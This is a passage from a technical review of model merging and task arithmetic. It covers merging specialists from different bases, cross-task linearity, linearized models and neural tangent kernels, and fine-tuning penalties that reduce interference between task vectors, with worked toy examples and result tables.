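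3. Match the neurons of the two bases with weight matching, and apply the same reordering to every specialist from the second base.
4. Average the two matched bases, and treat the result as the common base from which to compute task vectors.
5. Merge the specialists with a standard method such as task arithmetic. Each task keeps its own output layer.

This worked much less well than merging specialists from one base. With four tasks, task arithmetic had an average normalized accuracy of 46%, compared with 73% when the specialists shared a base. With twelve tasks, accuracy on the worst task was 7% of the specialist's.

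Sharma and colleagues traced part of the failure to variance collapse, which Jordan and colleagues had found in same-task merges. In deeper layers, the merged network's activations varied less compared with the specialist's and were further from them. Training a new output layer helped only slightly, so the poor fit of the old output layers was only part of the problem.

Jordan and colleagues' correction, REPAIR, was not enough. Using a mixture of data from all the tasks, it raised the normalized accuracy of plain weight averaging from 43% to 56% with four tasks but lowered it from 30% to 7% with twelve. The variance of the corrected network exploded rather than shrinking.

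Their alternative, task-specific activation correction (TACT), adjusts the merged network separately for each task. For the activation $X$ of each channel, it matches the mean and variance that task $t$'s specialist has on that task's data $\mathcal{D}_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_t}[X_{\text{merged}}] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_t}[X_t], \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal{D}_t}[X_{\text{merged}}] = \mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal{D}_t}[X_t].$$

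The table gives average normalized accuracy for task arithmetic with and without this correction.

| Tasks | Two bases, matched | Shared base | Two bases, matched, with TACT | Shared base, with TACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45.8% | 73.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% |
| 8 | 36.2% | 59.7% | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| 12 | 30.2% | 55.4% | 70.2% | 76.9% |

The correction reduces the disadvantage of having two bases from about 25 points to between 3 and 7. It also greatly improves merging from a shared base, so much of the damage it repairs comes from combining tasks rather than from having different bases. Some tasks still fall well below the average. With twelve tasks and two bases, the worst has a normalized accuracy of only 39%.

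These corrected networks don't meet the definition of composition given above, because there is no single set of weights with low loss on every task. TACT stores a separate set of corrections for each task, so someone has to specify an input's task before the network can process it. The corrections add only about 0.4% more parameters for a ViT-B/16.

Sharma and colleagues also searched directly for a point where a model does well on both tasks. For one pair of tasks, satellite scenes and tissue images, they scanned the plane spanned by the two task vectors and recorded the lower of the two normalized accuracies at each point. Without matching, this lower accuracy was poor everywhere. Matching neurons raised it moderately, but matching alone did not produce a point in the plane where the model did well on both tasks. The task-specific correction raised it a great deal.

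Barriers were still informative in one of their experiments. They fine-tuned vision transformers pretrained on the standard ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images, and found an error barrier between the base and its specialists. Adding twelve task vectors to this base gave a normalized accuracy of 33%, compared with 89% for a base pretrained on a version of ImageNet with 14 million images. A barrier between a base and its specialist may indicate that fine-tuning has moved the weights too far for the task vectors to combine well.

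All the tests with two bases used one architecture, and both bases were pretrained on the same data. Using more than two bases would require strong connectivity, with a single neuron order for each base.

### Cross-task linearity

If the barrier can't tell us whether skills combine, we might look at what the merged model computes. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, compared the activations inside a weight-averaged model with those of its parents. They call a layer's activations its features. Two models satisfy cross-task linearity if, for every layer $\ell$ and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

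$$h_\ell(x;\ \alpha\theta_i + (1-\alpha)\theta_j) \approx \alpha\, h_\ell(x;\theta_i) + (1-\alpha)\, h_\ell(x;\theta_j)$$

on inputs from both tasks. Averaging the weights then has nearly the same effect as running both models and averaging their features at each layer.

The merged model's features closely matched the weighted average of its parents' features in both direction and length. This held for small image classifiers fine-tuned on rotated digits or separate groups of CIFAR-100 classes, and for published vision transformers and T5 language models. The merged features matched this average much more closely than the parents' features matched each other, except where the parents were already nearly identical.

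Zhou and colleagues describe this as linear connection in features without linear connection in the loss. That depends on which definition of connectivity we use. They require the loss to be roughly constant along the line, and specialists fail this simply because their losses differ at the two ends. By Entezari's definition, there would be no barrier. If cross-task linearity holds exactly at the output and the loss is convex in the output, as the usual losses are, then

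$$\mathcal{L}_t(\alpha\theta_i + (1-\alpha)\theta_j) \le \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_t(\theta_i) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_t(\theta_j)$$

on every task. Cross-task linearity is therefore stronger than the absence of a hump. It tells us what the average will output, not just a limit on how bad it can be.

Suppose the specialist in a two-class task gives the right class a score of 4 and the wrong class 0. The other model, which has no training in the task, gives the right class 0.5 and the wrong class 1. Averaging gives 2.25 and 0.5, so the right class still wins. If the other model were confidently wrong, with scores of 0 and 6, averaging would give 2 and 3, and the wrong class would win. Cross-task linearity holds equally well in both cases, and neither has a barrier. The outcome depends on how strongly each model responds to inputs from the other's task.

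Zhou and colleagues tested whether averaged features carry both skills. They took two ViT-B/32 models, each with a different task vector added, averaged their features at block 9, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the base model. The resulting network did well on both tasks, while using features from only one of the two models gave only that model's skill. In CLIP, at least, averaging in the non-specialist's features seems to weaken the specialist's features without cancelling them.

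The same idea covers task arithmetic, because $\theta_0 + \lambda(\tau_1 + \tau_2)$ is the midpoint between $\theta_0 + 2\lambda\tau_1$ and $\theta_0 + 2\lambda\tau_2$. To extend it to $k$ task vectors, Zhou and colleagues had to assume that cross-task linearity is transitive: if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it holds between A and C. They then get

$$f\Big(x;\ \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\tau_i\Big) \approx \frac{1}{k+1}\Big[f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} f\big(x;\ \theta_0 + (k+1)\alpha_i\tau_i\big)\Big].$$

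They present this as a relaxed version of weight disentanglement. It splits the output into one piece per task vector, but disentanglement also requires each piece to be zero on the other tasks' inputs, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The vectors' effects may therefore add up and still interfere with each other. The theorem also applies only to a narrow range of coefficients. If cross-task linearity holds for single task vectors up to full strength, the theorem covers eight vectors only with coefficients up to 1/9.

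Pretraining appears to be what produces cross-task linearity. In experiments with ResNet-18, it became more accurate with longer pretraining and when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks mattered much less. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, apart from higher-order terms, the deviation from linearity is at most

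$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\theta_i - \theta_j\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ bounds how sharply the output curves as the weights change. Models that are half as far apart therefore have a bound a quarter as large.

The very wide networks that Ito and colleagues averaged without matching also act like an ensemble, but the ensemble quickly comes to favor one parent as the merge moves away from an equal average. With four layers, a weighted average of 75% model A and 25% model B acts like an ensemble weighted 99% to 1%, whereas cross-task linearity would give 75% to 25%. In such networks, a merged model could draw on both parents only near the midpoint.

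### Later tests of cross-task linearity

*SyMerge* (2024) confirmed the pattern for CLIP's ViT-B/32 by merging a model fine-tuned on scene recognition with each of seven models fine-tuned on other tasks. For every pair and every merging coefficient from 0.1 to 0.9, the merged model's output pointed in nearly the same direction as the weighted average of the two fine-tuned models' outputs.

Large language models fit this pattern less well. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, merged versions of Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion weights) fine-tuned on mathematics, coding and translation. They compared the change in output features after merging with the weighted sum of the changes from the separate fine-tunings. The two differed clearly for whole models but agreed much better for individual layers, attention blocks and feed-forward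 blocks.

This is a weaker property than cross-task linearity. Dai and colleagues gave the original and merged versions of a block the same input, but in a complete merged model each block receives the output of the merged blocks before it, so small deviations can build up with depth. Their finding is still useful for merging. When they calculated separate coefficients for each block from 30 examples per task, the merged models outperformed standard task arithmetic.

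A 2026 experiment tested whether deviations from linearity are what ruins a merge. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, applied to the activations inside Qwen2.5 the additivity test that Zhu and colleagues had applied to its logits. The part of the combined model's activations that the separate effects don't explain is

$$I_\ell = h_\ell^{AB} - h_\ell^{A} - h_\ell^{B} + h_\ell^{0},$$

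where the superscripts name the task vectors added and 0 marks the base model. Agreement with cross-task linearity was high, with cosine similarities between 0.93 and 0.98. Zhu then took merged models whose performance had collapsed and subtracted $I_\ell$ from their activations while they ran, which made the effects of the two vectors exactly additive at that layer.

Performance did not recover. The result held at two model sizes and for two ways of producing the collapse, and every repair test that Zhu had specified in advance failed. Among the collapsed models, the merging method that best preserved behaviour also had the highest measured interaction. Zhu concludes that the damage comes from what each task vector does by itself, not from how the two interact. As with the confidently wrong model in the two-class example, the effects add up as predicted but the combined result is bad.

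### What a measurement of composability should report

A barrier compares the merged model with a mixture of its parents, so a measurement of composability needs a different reference for each task: the specialist. It also needs the base model, because a merge can look successful by keeping abilities that the base already had. If the base scores 50% on a task and the specialist 90%, a merged model that scores 50% has a normalized accuracy of 56% but has gained nothing from the task vector. The share of the improvement that survives is more informative:

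$$r_t = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}_t(\theta^*)}{\mathcal{L}_t(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}_t(\theta_t)}.$$

This share is 1 if the merged model matches the specialist and 0 if it is no better than the base. In the opening example, the share would be 0.5 if the base had a loss of 2.0 on task 1, as model 2 does. The split CIFAR-100 experiment is a reason to calculate the share for accuracy as well, since a merged model can lower its loss by becoming less confident.

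An evaluation should report these figures for every task, or at least for the worst one, using the same merged model with the same coefficients. Choosing the best coefficient separately for each task would produce figures for several different models. If the method uses task-specific corrections, masks or output layers, the evaluation should also specify who or what identifies the task.

How well skills will combine can be partly predicted before merging. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) does this with linear approximations of the models' outputs. It used a single set of approximations to rank all 57 combinations of two or more tasks from a group of six, and the ranking agreed closely with the accuracy of the actual merged models. Where cross-task linearity holds, a plain average can be checked even more simply, by running the parents on each task and averaging their outputs. If that ensemble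 gets a task wrong, the model with averaged weights probably will too.

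## Is linear behaviour the reason task vectors add?

If a network's output were a linear function of its weights, adding two task vectors would add their effects on the output. Real networks are not linear in their weights, but a smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, and fine-tuning often moves a pretrained network's weights only a short way. Several groups, including Ilharco and colleagues, therefore suspected that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning keeps the weights in the region where the network is nearly linear.

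### The linearized model

For base weights $\theta_0$ and a small weight change $\tau$, keeping only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion gives

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta_0+\tau) = f(x;\theta_0) + \tau^\top \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

The linearized model approximates the network's output at weights $\theta_0 + \tau$ by $f(x;\theta_0) + \tau^\top \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ has one entry per weight, giving how fast the output on input $x$ changes as that weight changes. The linearized model has as many weights as the network. It is linear in $\tau$, but it can still be a complicated function of the image or text $x$, because the gradient depends on $x$ in a complicated way. The functions it can produce form the tangent space of the network at $\theta_0$.

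With several task vectors, the formula becomes

$$f_{\text{lin}}\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big) = f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_t \alpha_t\,\tau_t^\top \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

No two task vectors are multiplied together, so none of them can change what another one does.

The linear approximation predicts that averaging models' weights gives the same output as an ensemble of those models, and that the merged model's features are averages of the parents' features, as Zhou and colleagues found. Its error grows roughly with the square of the weight change, which explains why small learning rates and short fine-tuning help. In theory, the approximation becomes exact as a network's width goes to infinity, and remains so throughout training.

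### How training on one input affects another

Linearity also lets us calculate how training on one input changes the output on another. Suppose the output is a single number and SGD takes one step on the input $x'$. If $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, the step changes the weights by $-\eta\,\ell'\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$. The output on some other input $x$ then changes by

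$$-\eta\,\ell'\;\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0) = -\eta\,\ell'\,k(x,x').$$

The inner product $k(x,x')$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Training on $x'$ does not change the output on $x$ if the kernel is zero, but changes both outputs if it is large.

The gradients in the linearized model are all taken at $\theta_0$, so the kernel stays fixed during training. Adding up the steps over a task's training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ gives the trained model

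$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_{\nu=1}^{n}\beta_\nu\,k(x_\nu,x),$$

where $\beta_\nu$ collects all the steps taken on $x_\nu$. A task's effect on any input is therefore a weighted sum of the kernel between that input and the training examples.

### Effects that add and still interfere

Additivity does not make a task vector's effect small on other tasks' inputs. Suppose a linearized model already contains $\alpha_t\tau_t$, and we add $\alpha_s\tau_s$. The output on $x$ changes by $\alpha_s\tau_s^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$. For task $s$ to leave task $t$ alone at every value of $\alpha_s$, we need

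$$\tau_s^\top\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) = 0 \qquad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{D}_t.$$

*Mastering Task Arithmetic* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) derives this condition and points out that linearizing a model does not guarantee it. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) also says that linearization alone does not ensure disentanglement.

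A network with two weights is enough to see the problem. Let the input be a pair of numbers and the output be

$$f(x;a,b) = a\,x_1 + b\,x_2,$$

with base weights $(0,0)$. The output is exactly linear in the weights, and the gradient at $x$ is $x$ itself. Task 1 has the single input $(1,0)$ with the right answer 2, and task 2 has the input $(1,1)$ with the right answer 4. Gradient descent moves the weights only along the input it trains on, so it ends at $\tau_1=(2,0)$ and $\tau_2=(2,2)$.

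| Weights | Output on task 1's input | Output on task 2's input |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau_1 = (2,0)$ | 2 | 2 |
| $\tau_2 = (2,2)$ | 2 | 4 |
| $\tau_1+\tau_2 = (4,2)$ | 4 | 6 |
| Right answer | 2 | 4 |

The effects add exactly, but the combined model gets both tasks wrong. Scaling the vectors doesn't fix this. Halving both corrects the first answer, but the model then outputs 3 on the second input, which is still wrong.

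Some task vectors would work. The vector $(2,-2)$ gives 2 on task 1's input and 0 on task 2's, while $(0,4)$ gives 0 and 4. Their sum, $(2,2)$, gives the correct output on both tasks. But nothing in ordinary training favours these vectors, because training on one task never uses the other's input.

The earlier network $a^2\,\mathrm{relu}(x)+b^2\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ is the opposite case. Its output is not linear in the weights, but its two task vectors don't interfere, so neither property implies the other.

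The experiment without pretraining by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues is a real example of additivity without disentanglement. Linearized ViT-B/32 models trained from random weights averaged 27.8% accuracy on single tasks. Adding all eight task vectors reduced the average to 3.8%, even though the effects of task vectors add exactly in linearized models.

### Testing the linear explanation on CLIP

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning keeps CLIP in the region where the network is nearly linear. If so, a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way should perform about as well on its task as the linearized model with the same task vector applied. The linearized versions were much less accurate for all three sizes of vision transformer.

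This rules out linear fine-tuning, but the linear part of each task vector's effect could still be what remains when the vectors are added. To test this, they also added all eight ordinary task vectors to the linearized model, choosing the best scaling factor for it separately. Finally, they fine-tuned the linearized model so that training could find the weight changes that work best in the tangent space. The table gives the results for ViT-B/32 in percent. The subtraction columns give accuracy on the task to be forgotten, where lower is better, and on the ImageNet control.

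| Model | Addition: accuracy | Addition: normalized accuracy | Subtraction: target task | Subtraction: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 | – | 48.4 | 63.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 | 60.7 |
| Ordinary task vectors in the linearized model | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 | 60.3 |
| Fine-tuning of the linearized model | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 | 60.8 |

Applying the ordinary task vectors to the linearized model lowered addition accuracy by 14 points. Task arithmetic in CLIP must therefore also depend on the task vectors' nonlinear effects.

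Yet normalized accuracy rose from 76.5% to 81.9%. The linearized specialists were less accurate to begin with, but they lost a smaller share of their accuracy when their task vectors were added together. Dividing accuracy by normalized accuracy puts the specialists' own accuracy at roughly 93% for the ordinary ones and 70% for the linearized ones. The maps of disentanglement error are consistent with this interpretation, since the linearized model had a larger region of low error around the base weights.

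Linearizing a network can make a task vector less accurate on its own task without causing interference from other task vectors. The network $a^2\,\mathrm{relu}(x)+b^2\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ is an example. Linearizing it at $a=b=1$ replaces $a^2$ with $1+2(a-1)$, so the task vector that took $a$ from 1 to 3 now gives $5x$ on positive inputs instead of the correct $9x$. The other task's vector still has no effect on positive inputs.

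Fine-tuning the linearized model recovers most of the lost skill and keeps the lower interference. The same rough division gives a single-task accuracy of about 90%, and the combined model is about five points more accurate than with ordinary fine-tuning. Subtraction benefits more, with accuracy on the target task falling to 10.9% instead of 24.0%, while accuracy on the control task is almost the same for both methods. For addition, the advantage shrinks as models get larger.

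These results refute the claim that task vectors add because ordinary fine-tuning is linear, at least for CLIP under this training recipe. Favero repeats that conclusion in his thesis. They leave open a more modest claim, that linearity makes task vectors combine better. A second-order expansion suggests why it might:

$$f(x;\theta_0+\tau_t+\tau_s) - f(x;\theta_0+\tau_t) \approx \tau_s^\top\nabla_\theta f + \tfrac12\,\tau_s^\top H\,\tau_s + \tau_t^\top H\,\tau_s.$$

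Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output on $x$, taken at $\theta_0$ like the gradient. The left side is the interference from task $s$ on an input from task $t$. A linearized model has only the first of the three terms. Removing the other two doesn't guarantee less total interference, because terms of opposite sign can cancel, but it makes the observed improvement less surprising.

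The tests also concern only one kind of linearity, that of the model's linear approximation at the base weights. Cross-task linearity compares a merged model with the fine-tuned models it was made from, and it could hold even where the approximation at the base weights is inaccurate. *Efficient Model Editing with Task Vector Bases* (2025) instead relates a merged model's error to the length of the task vectors, their similarity and the local smoothness of the loss.

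Many theorists still assume the tangent approximation. *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (2026), for example, assumes it for small task vectors and then describes weight disentanglement as the ideal. The approximation makes it possible to calculate interference, but the calculation still has to be checked against ordinary fine-tuned models.

### Kernel functions confined to one task

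Why would a linearized CLIP satisfy the interference condition even roughly? Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues look for the answer in the kernel. Any such kernel can be split into eigenfunctions $\phi_\rho$ with weights $\lambda_\rho$:

$$k(x,x') = \sum_\rho \lambda_\rho\,\phi_\rho(x)\,\phi_\rho(x').$$

A linearized model learns a combination $\sum_\rho c_\rho\,\phi_\rho(x)$ of these functions. Suppose some of the eigenfunctions are zero everywhere except on traffic signs, and the model needs only those to learn the traffic-sign task. The function it learns is then zero on all other images. If every task has its own set of such localized eigenfunctions, the tasks can't interfere. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient for task arithmetic.

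To see whether CLIP meets it, they computed the kernel between images from a training task and images from both that task and a control task. They then calculated the local energy at each image,

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{loc}}(x) = \sum_\rho \phi_\rho(x)^2,$$

which is large where the eigenfunctions in use are large. For ViT-B/32 trained on aerial photographs, with photographs of cars as the control, the energy was significantly higher on the aerial photographs. They take this as confirmation that task arithmetic relies on localized eigenfunctions. The measurement does fit that explanation, but it describes the linearized model, and the preceding tests had just shown that ordinary fine-tuning behaves differently.

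They add that localized eigenfunctions are not always necessary, because eigenfunctions that extend over several tasks can cancel on the inputs where they aren't wanted. This happens in the two-weight linear network. On the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, one eigenfunction has the values 0.53 and 0.85, and the other has 0.85 and −0.53, so neither is localized. Adding 1.05 times the first to 1.70 times the second gives 2 on task 1's input and, up to rounding, 0 on task 2's. This combination is the function of the non-interfering vector $(2,-2)$.

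Such cancellation is impossible if the eigenfunctions are linearly independent on each task's inputs taken separately. Localization is then necessary, so a kernel without it can't do task arithmetic. According to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, the kernels of fully connected and convolutional networks at random initialization are examples of such kernels.

### Penalizing the effect on other tasks

If interference in a linearized model is the product of a task vector with another task's gradients, training can penalize that product directly. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tune the linearized model on task $t$ with the loss

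$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{s\neq t}\big\|(\theta-\theta_0)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x_s;\theta_0)\big\|^2,$$

where $x_s$ is an input from task $s$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight example, a penalty on task 1's effect at $(1,1)$ pulls its vector from $(2,0)$ toward $(2,-2)$. The penalty needs inputs from the other tasks but no labels. To save computation, Yoshida and colleagues penalize one other task at a time and rotate through them.

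The average size of the product for a pair of tasks is called τJp. Without the penalty, it was 4.1 for cars and handwritten digits but 10.1 for the two sets of satellite and aerial photographs, so similar tasks had more effect on each other. The penalty reduced these values to 0.7 and 1.7. Pairs with a lower τJp also kept more of their accuracy when their task vectors were added, with a correlation of −0.80 for ViT-B/32.

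With all eight tasks, the penalty raised ViT-B/32's addition accuracy from 74.3% to 84.5% and its normalized accuracy from 85.0% to 97.6%. For subtraction, it lowered accuracy on the target task from 11.8% to 6.7%. The scaling factor now hardly matters for addition, since adding the vectors at full strength gave 84.2%. Subtraction still needs tuning because it has no natural stopping point. If there were no interference, one could subtract ever larger multiples of the vector without harming anything else.

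This experiment separates linearity from non-interference unusually well. The models with and without the penalty are both exactly linear in their weights, so the effects of their task vectors add equally well. Linearity therefore can't explain the ten-point gain, which probably comes from less interference.

The method has two practical drawbacks. A forward pass through a linearized model takes two to three times as long as through the original, and training a task vector requires inputs from the tasks it will later be combined with. The second requirement can be relaxed. When Yoshida and colleagues trained the tasks in sequence and penalized only the effect on earlier ones, accuracy was still 83.6%. They could also repair an existing linearized task vector by training it further with the penalty. For satellite photographs and house numbers, a pair that interfered badly, about 100 extra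 steps raised normalized accuracy above 99%.

### Sharing matrices instead of data

Different teams often can't share their data. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, therefore replace the inputs with a summary of their gradients. Averaged over task $t$'s inputs, the squared effect of $\tau_s$ in a linearized model is

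$$\tau_s^\top G_t\,\tau_s, \qquad G_t = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_t}\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big],$$

where $J(x)$ contains the gradients of all the outputs on $x$. Once someone has computed $G_t$, no one needs the data. But $G_t$ has a row and a column for every weight in the network, which makes it far too large to store.

The way around this is an approximation from research on optimization. Consider one layer whose weight matrix changes by $\Delta W$. If $a$ is the activation entering the layer and $g$ is the gradient of an output with respect to what leaves it, then the change in that output is $g^\top\Delta W\,a$. Treating $a$ and $g$ as statistically independent gives

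$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g^\top\Delta W\,a)^2\big] \approx \mathrm{tr}\big(B\,\Delta W\,A\,\Delta W^\top\big), \qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad B=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

Only the two small matrices $A$ and $B$ have to be stored for each layer. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, together they have about 1.2 million entries, while the layer's full block of $G_t$ has about 350 billion. Porrello and colleagues also merge the matrices of all the other tasks into one pair per layer, so the resources needed for training don't grow with the number of tasks.

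The approximation seems to lose little accuracy on images. With all eight task vectors added, ViT-B/32 reached 86.0%, compared with 78.8% for linearized fine-tuning without a penalty and 85.6% for the method of Yoshida and colleagues. After subtraction, accuracy on the target task was 3.4%. On six language tasks with T5-Base, however, the method that uses the other tasks' data reached 81.3%, compared with 78.7% for the approximation.

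Computing the matrices for all eight image tasks took about four minutes, using 128 examples per task. Training took roughly a third as long as with Yoshida's penalty and used 12% more memory than linearized fine-tuning alone. The method still requires each team to compute its matrices from its own data and share them before the others train.

As with Yoshida's penalty, the models compared are all exactly linear, so the gain again supports non-interference. Porrello and colleagues also measured the effect of each task vector on individual images. With the penalty, a task vector had almost no effect on images from other tasks. With linearized fine-tuning alone, its effects on its own task's images and on other images were much less clearly separated.

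### Training only some of the weights

A simpler approach, from *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024), is to fine-tune a transformer's attention layers and leave everything else fixed. The model stays an ordinary network, so running it takes no extra computation. Porrello and colleagues found that training this way took 6.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 8.5 for ordinary fine-tuning and 11.5 for linearized fine-tuning.

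Supporters of fine-tuning only the attention layers attribute its benefit to linearity, arguing that the transformer then behaves more like a linearized model. In tests by Porrello and colleagues, this method raised ViT-B/32's addition accuracy from 73.5% to 78.2%, about as high as with linearized fine-tuning. On T5-Base, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

Results at different scaling factors raise doubts about the explanation. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* reports strong disentanglement over a wider range of coefficients. But when Porrello and colleagues added all eight vectors at full strength, attention-only fine-tuning reached only 22.5% accuracy, compared with 32.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 76.7% for linearized fine-tuning. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the maps of disentanglement error combine only two vectors at a time, and adding eight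 moves the weights much farther from the base model. Still, any linear behaviour that attention-only training produces does not seem to extend that far.

Adding Porrello and colleagues' penalty to attention-only training raised the best accuracy to 83.1% and the full-strength accuracy to 60.3%. Their formula is exact only for linearized models, so these gains are evidence that the interference condition remains useful when the model is only roughly linear.

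Iurada and colleagues instead train only the weights to which the output has low sensitivity across tasks. This follows the interference condition closely, because a task vector has little effect on another task if it changes only weights whose gradients on that task are small.

### Do perpendicular weight changes prevent interference?

Liu and colleagues look for the cause of disentanglement in the features that different tasks use. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a feature. If the network's outputs on inputs from tasks $t$ and $s$ depend on separate sets of features, training on $s$ changes only columns that don't affect $t$. They prove that, under the linear approximation, this specialization leads to disentanglement. They also prove that it makes the columns belonging to different tasks perpendicular.

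As evidence, they report that the angles between columns in CLIP cluster sharply around 90 degrees. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly all pairs of directions in high dimensions are close to perpendicular. The angle between two random vectors with 768 entries is typically within a few degrees of 90.

Tasks that share features break the proof's assumption, so Liu and colleagues add a penalty to fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each layer's weight change $\Delta W$ toward being perpendicular and of length 1:

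$$\lambda\sum_{\ell}\big\|(\Delta W^{(\ell)})^\top\Delta W^{(\ell)} - I\big\|^2.$$

Computing the penalty requires nothing from the other tasks. Liu and colleagues argue that it limits the length of each task vector and makes different tasks' vectors nearly perpendicular. The angles they measured support the second claim. But to conclude that perpendicular vectors interfere little, they assume that a task's gradients point in much the same direction as its task vector.

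The two-weight linear network shows what can go wrong without that assumption. The vectors $(2,0)$ and $(0,4)$ each solve their own task and are perpendicular, but their sum gives 6 on task 2's input instead of 4. The vectors $(2,-2)$ and $(0,4)$ don't interfere, even though they are 135 degrees apart. Interference depends on the angle between one task's vector and the other task's gradients, and the angle between the two vectors is only a proxy for it.

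The penalty gave modest gains. For ViT-B/32, it raised addition accuracy from 70.3% to 73.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, from 74.7% to 76.4% with linearized fine-tuning and from 78.1% to 80.9% with attention-only fine-tuning. With ordinary fine-tuning, it also reduced accuracy on the target task after subtraction, where lower is better, from 25.1% to 18.6%.

The gains in normalized accuracy look much larger, from 77.6% to 93.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and from 87.0% to 99.8% for attention-only. Liu and colleagues interpret values near 100% as almost no interference. But if we divide accuracy by normalized accuracy again, the ordinary specialists appear to have fallen from about 91% to about 78% on their own tasks, and the attention-only specialists from about 90% to 81%. Much of the improvement in the ratio therefore seems to come from weaker specialists. We would expect a penalty that keeps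 task vectors short to have this effect.

The results for ordinary fine-tuning show that task vectors can combine better without a linearized model. We can't tell from them whether the improvement comes from less interference, shorter vectors or more nearly linear behaviour, because the penalty may change all three at once.

### Separating linearity from non-interference

Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, trained ordinary networks to have each property and compared the results. Their method, DELTA, trains two copies of the base model together on the same task. One is a linearized teacher, and the other is an ordinary student that learns to do the task and to reproduce the teacher's last-layer activations. The student has to match the teacher when their task vectors are scaled to between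 half and full strength, so it also copies how the teacher responds to scaling. Both are trained with a penalty like that of Porrello and colleagues, but computed from a broad reference dataset, so nobody needs to know in advance which tasks will be merged. For images, this dataset is a sample of a large version of ImageNet.

Sommariva and colleagues also tested the earlier methods on the same eight tasks. The table gives their results for ViT-B/32, in percent.

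| Method | Output linear in the weights | All vectors at full strength | Best common scaling factor | Normalized accuracy, best factor | Target task after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 32.0 | 73.5 | 80.4 | 20.4 |
| Attention-only | No | 22.5 | 78.2 | 86.3 | 16.7 |
| Iurada and colleagues | No | 53.3 | 77.9 | 87.7 | 18.4 |
| Linearized fine-tuning | Yes | 77.4 | 78.9 | 89.8 | 9.3 |
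| Yoshida and colleagues | Yes | 85.0 | 85.6 | 98.2 | 3.0 |
| Porrello and colleagues | Yes | 86.0 | 86.1 | 97.8 | 2.8 |
| DELTA | No | 88.3 | 88.3 | 98.3 | 9.6 |

DELTA has the best addition accuracy even though its student is an ordinary network. The student also did better than its linearized teacher after merging, which Sommariva and colleagues attribute to the student's greater freedom to fit each task. Good addition therefore doesn't require strict linearity. In subtraction, however, both penalized linearized methods removed the target task much more thoroughly than DELTA did.

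The student behaves almost linearly. To check this, Sommariva and colleagues averaged the activations of the eight fine-tuned students and compared them with the activations of a single model whose weights were the average of the students' weights. In a linear model the two are identical, and for DELTA the difference was close to zero. Copying the teacher contributed most to this linearity, while the penalty contributed most to localization, meaning that fine-tuning changed activations on the task's own images but barely changed them on other images.

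They then removed one ingredient at a time. Copying the teacher without any penalty improved the merged model substantially over ordinary fine-tuning, but using the penalty without a teacher came closer to the full method. They conclude that localization matters most for task arithmetic. The penalty also discourages large movements away from the base, which probably makes the student more linear, so the experiment doesn't fully separate localization from linearity. Still, these results and the gains from penalties in exactly linear models are good evidence that low interference matters more than linearity when tasks have separate inputs.

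DELTA adds no overhead at inference, but training takes three times as long and uses twice as much memory as ordinary fine-tuning. Linearized models take fewer resources to train than DELTA but are slower at inference.

Linearity may matter more when tasks share their inputs. Sommariva and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama language model with a billion weights for helpfulness and, separately, for preferences about verbosity, then added the two task vectors in different proportions. Both vectors are meant to affect the answer to any prompt, so they cannot act on separate inputs, and a user instead needs their effects to add predictably. The students in this preliminary test were trained to imitate a linearized teacher, with no penalty for interference. They came close to the trade-off between helpfulness and brevity that fully linearized models achieved, as scored by a reward model. On preference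 accuracy, which is measured on pairs of answers, they did better than a combination of ordinarily fine-tuned models but slightly worse than the linearized ones.

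## Do larger models combine better, and how many task vectors can one model hold?

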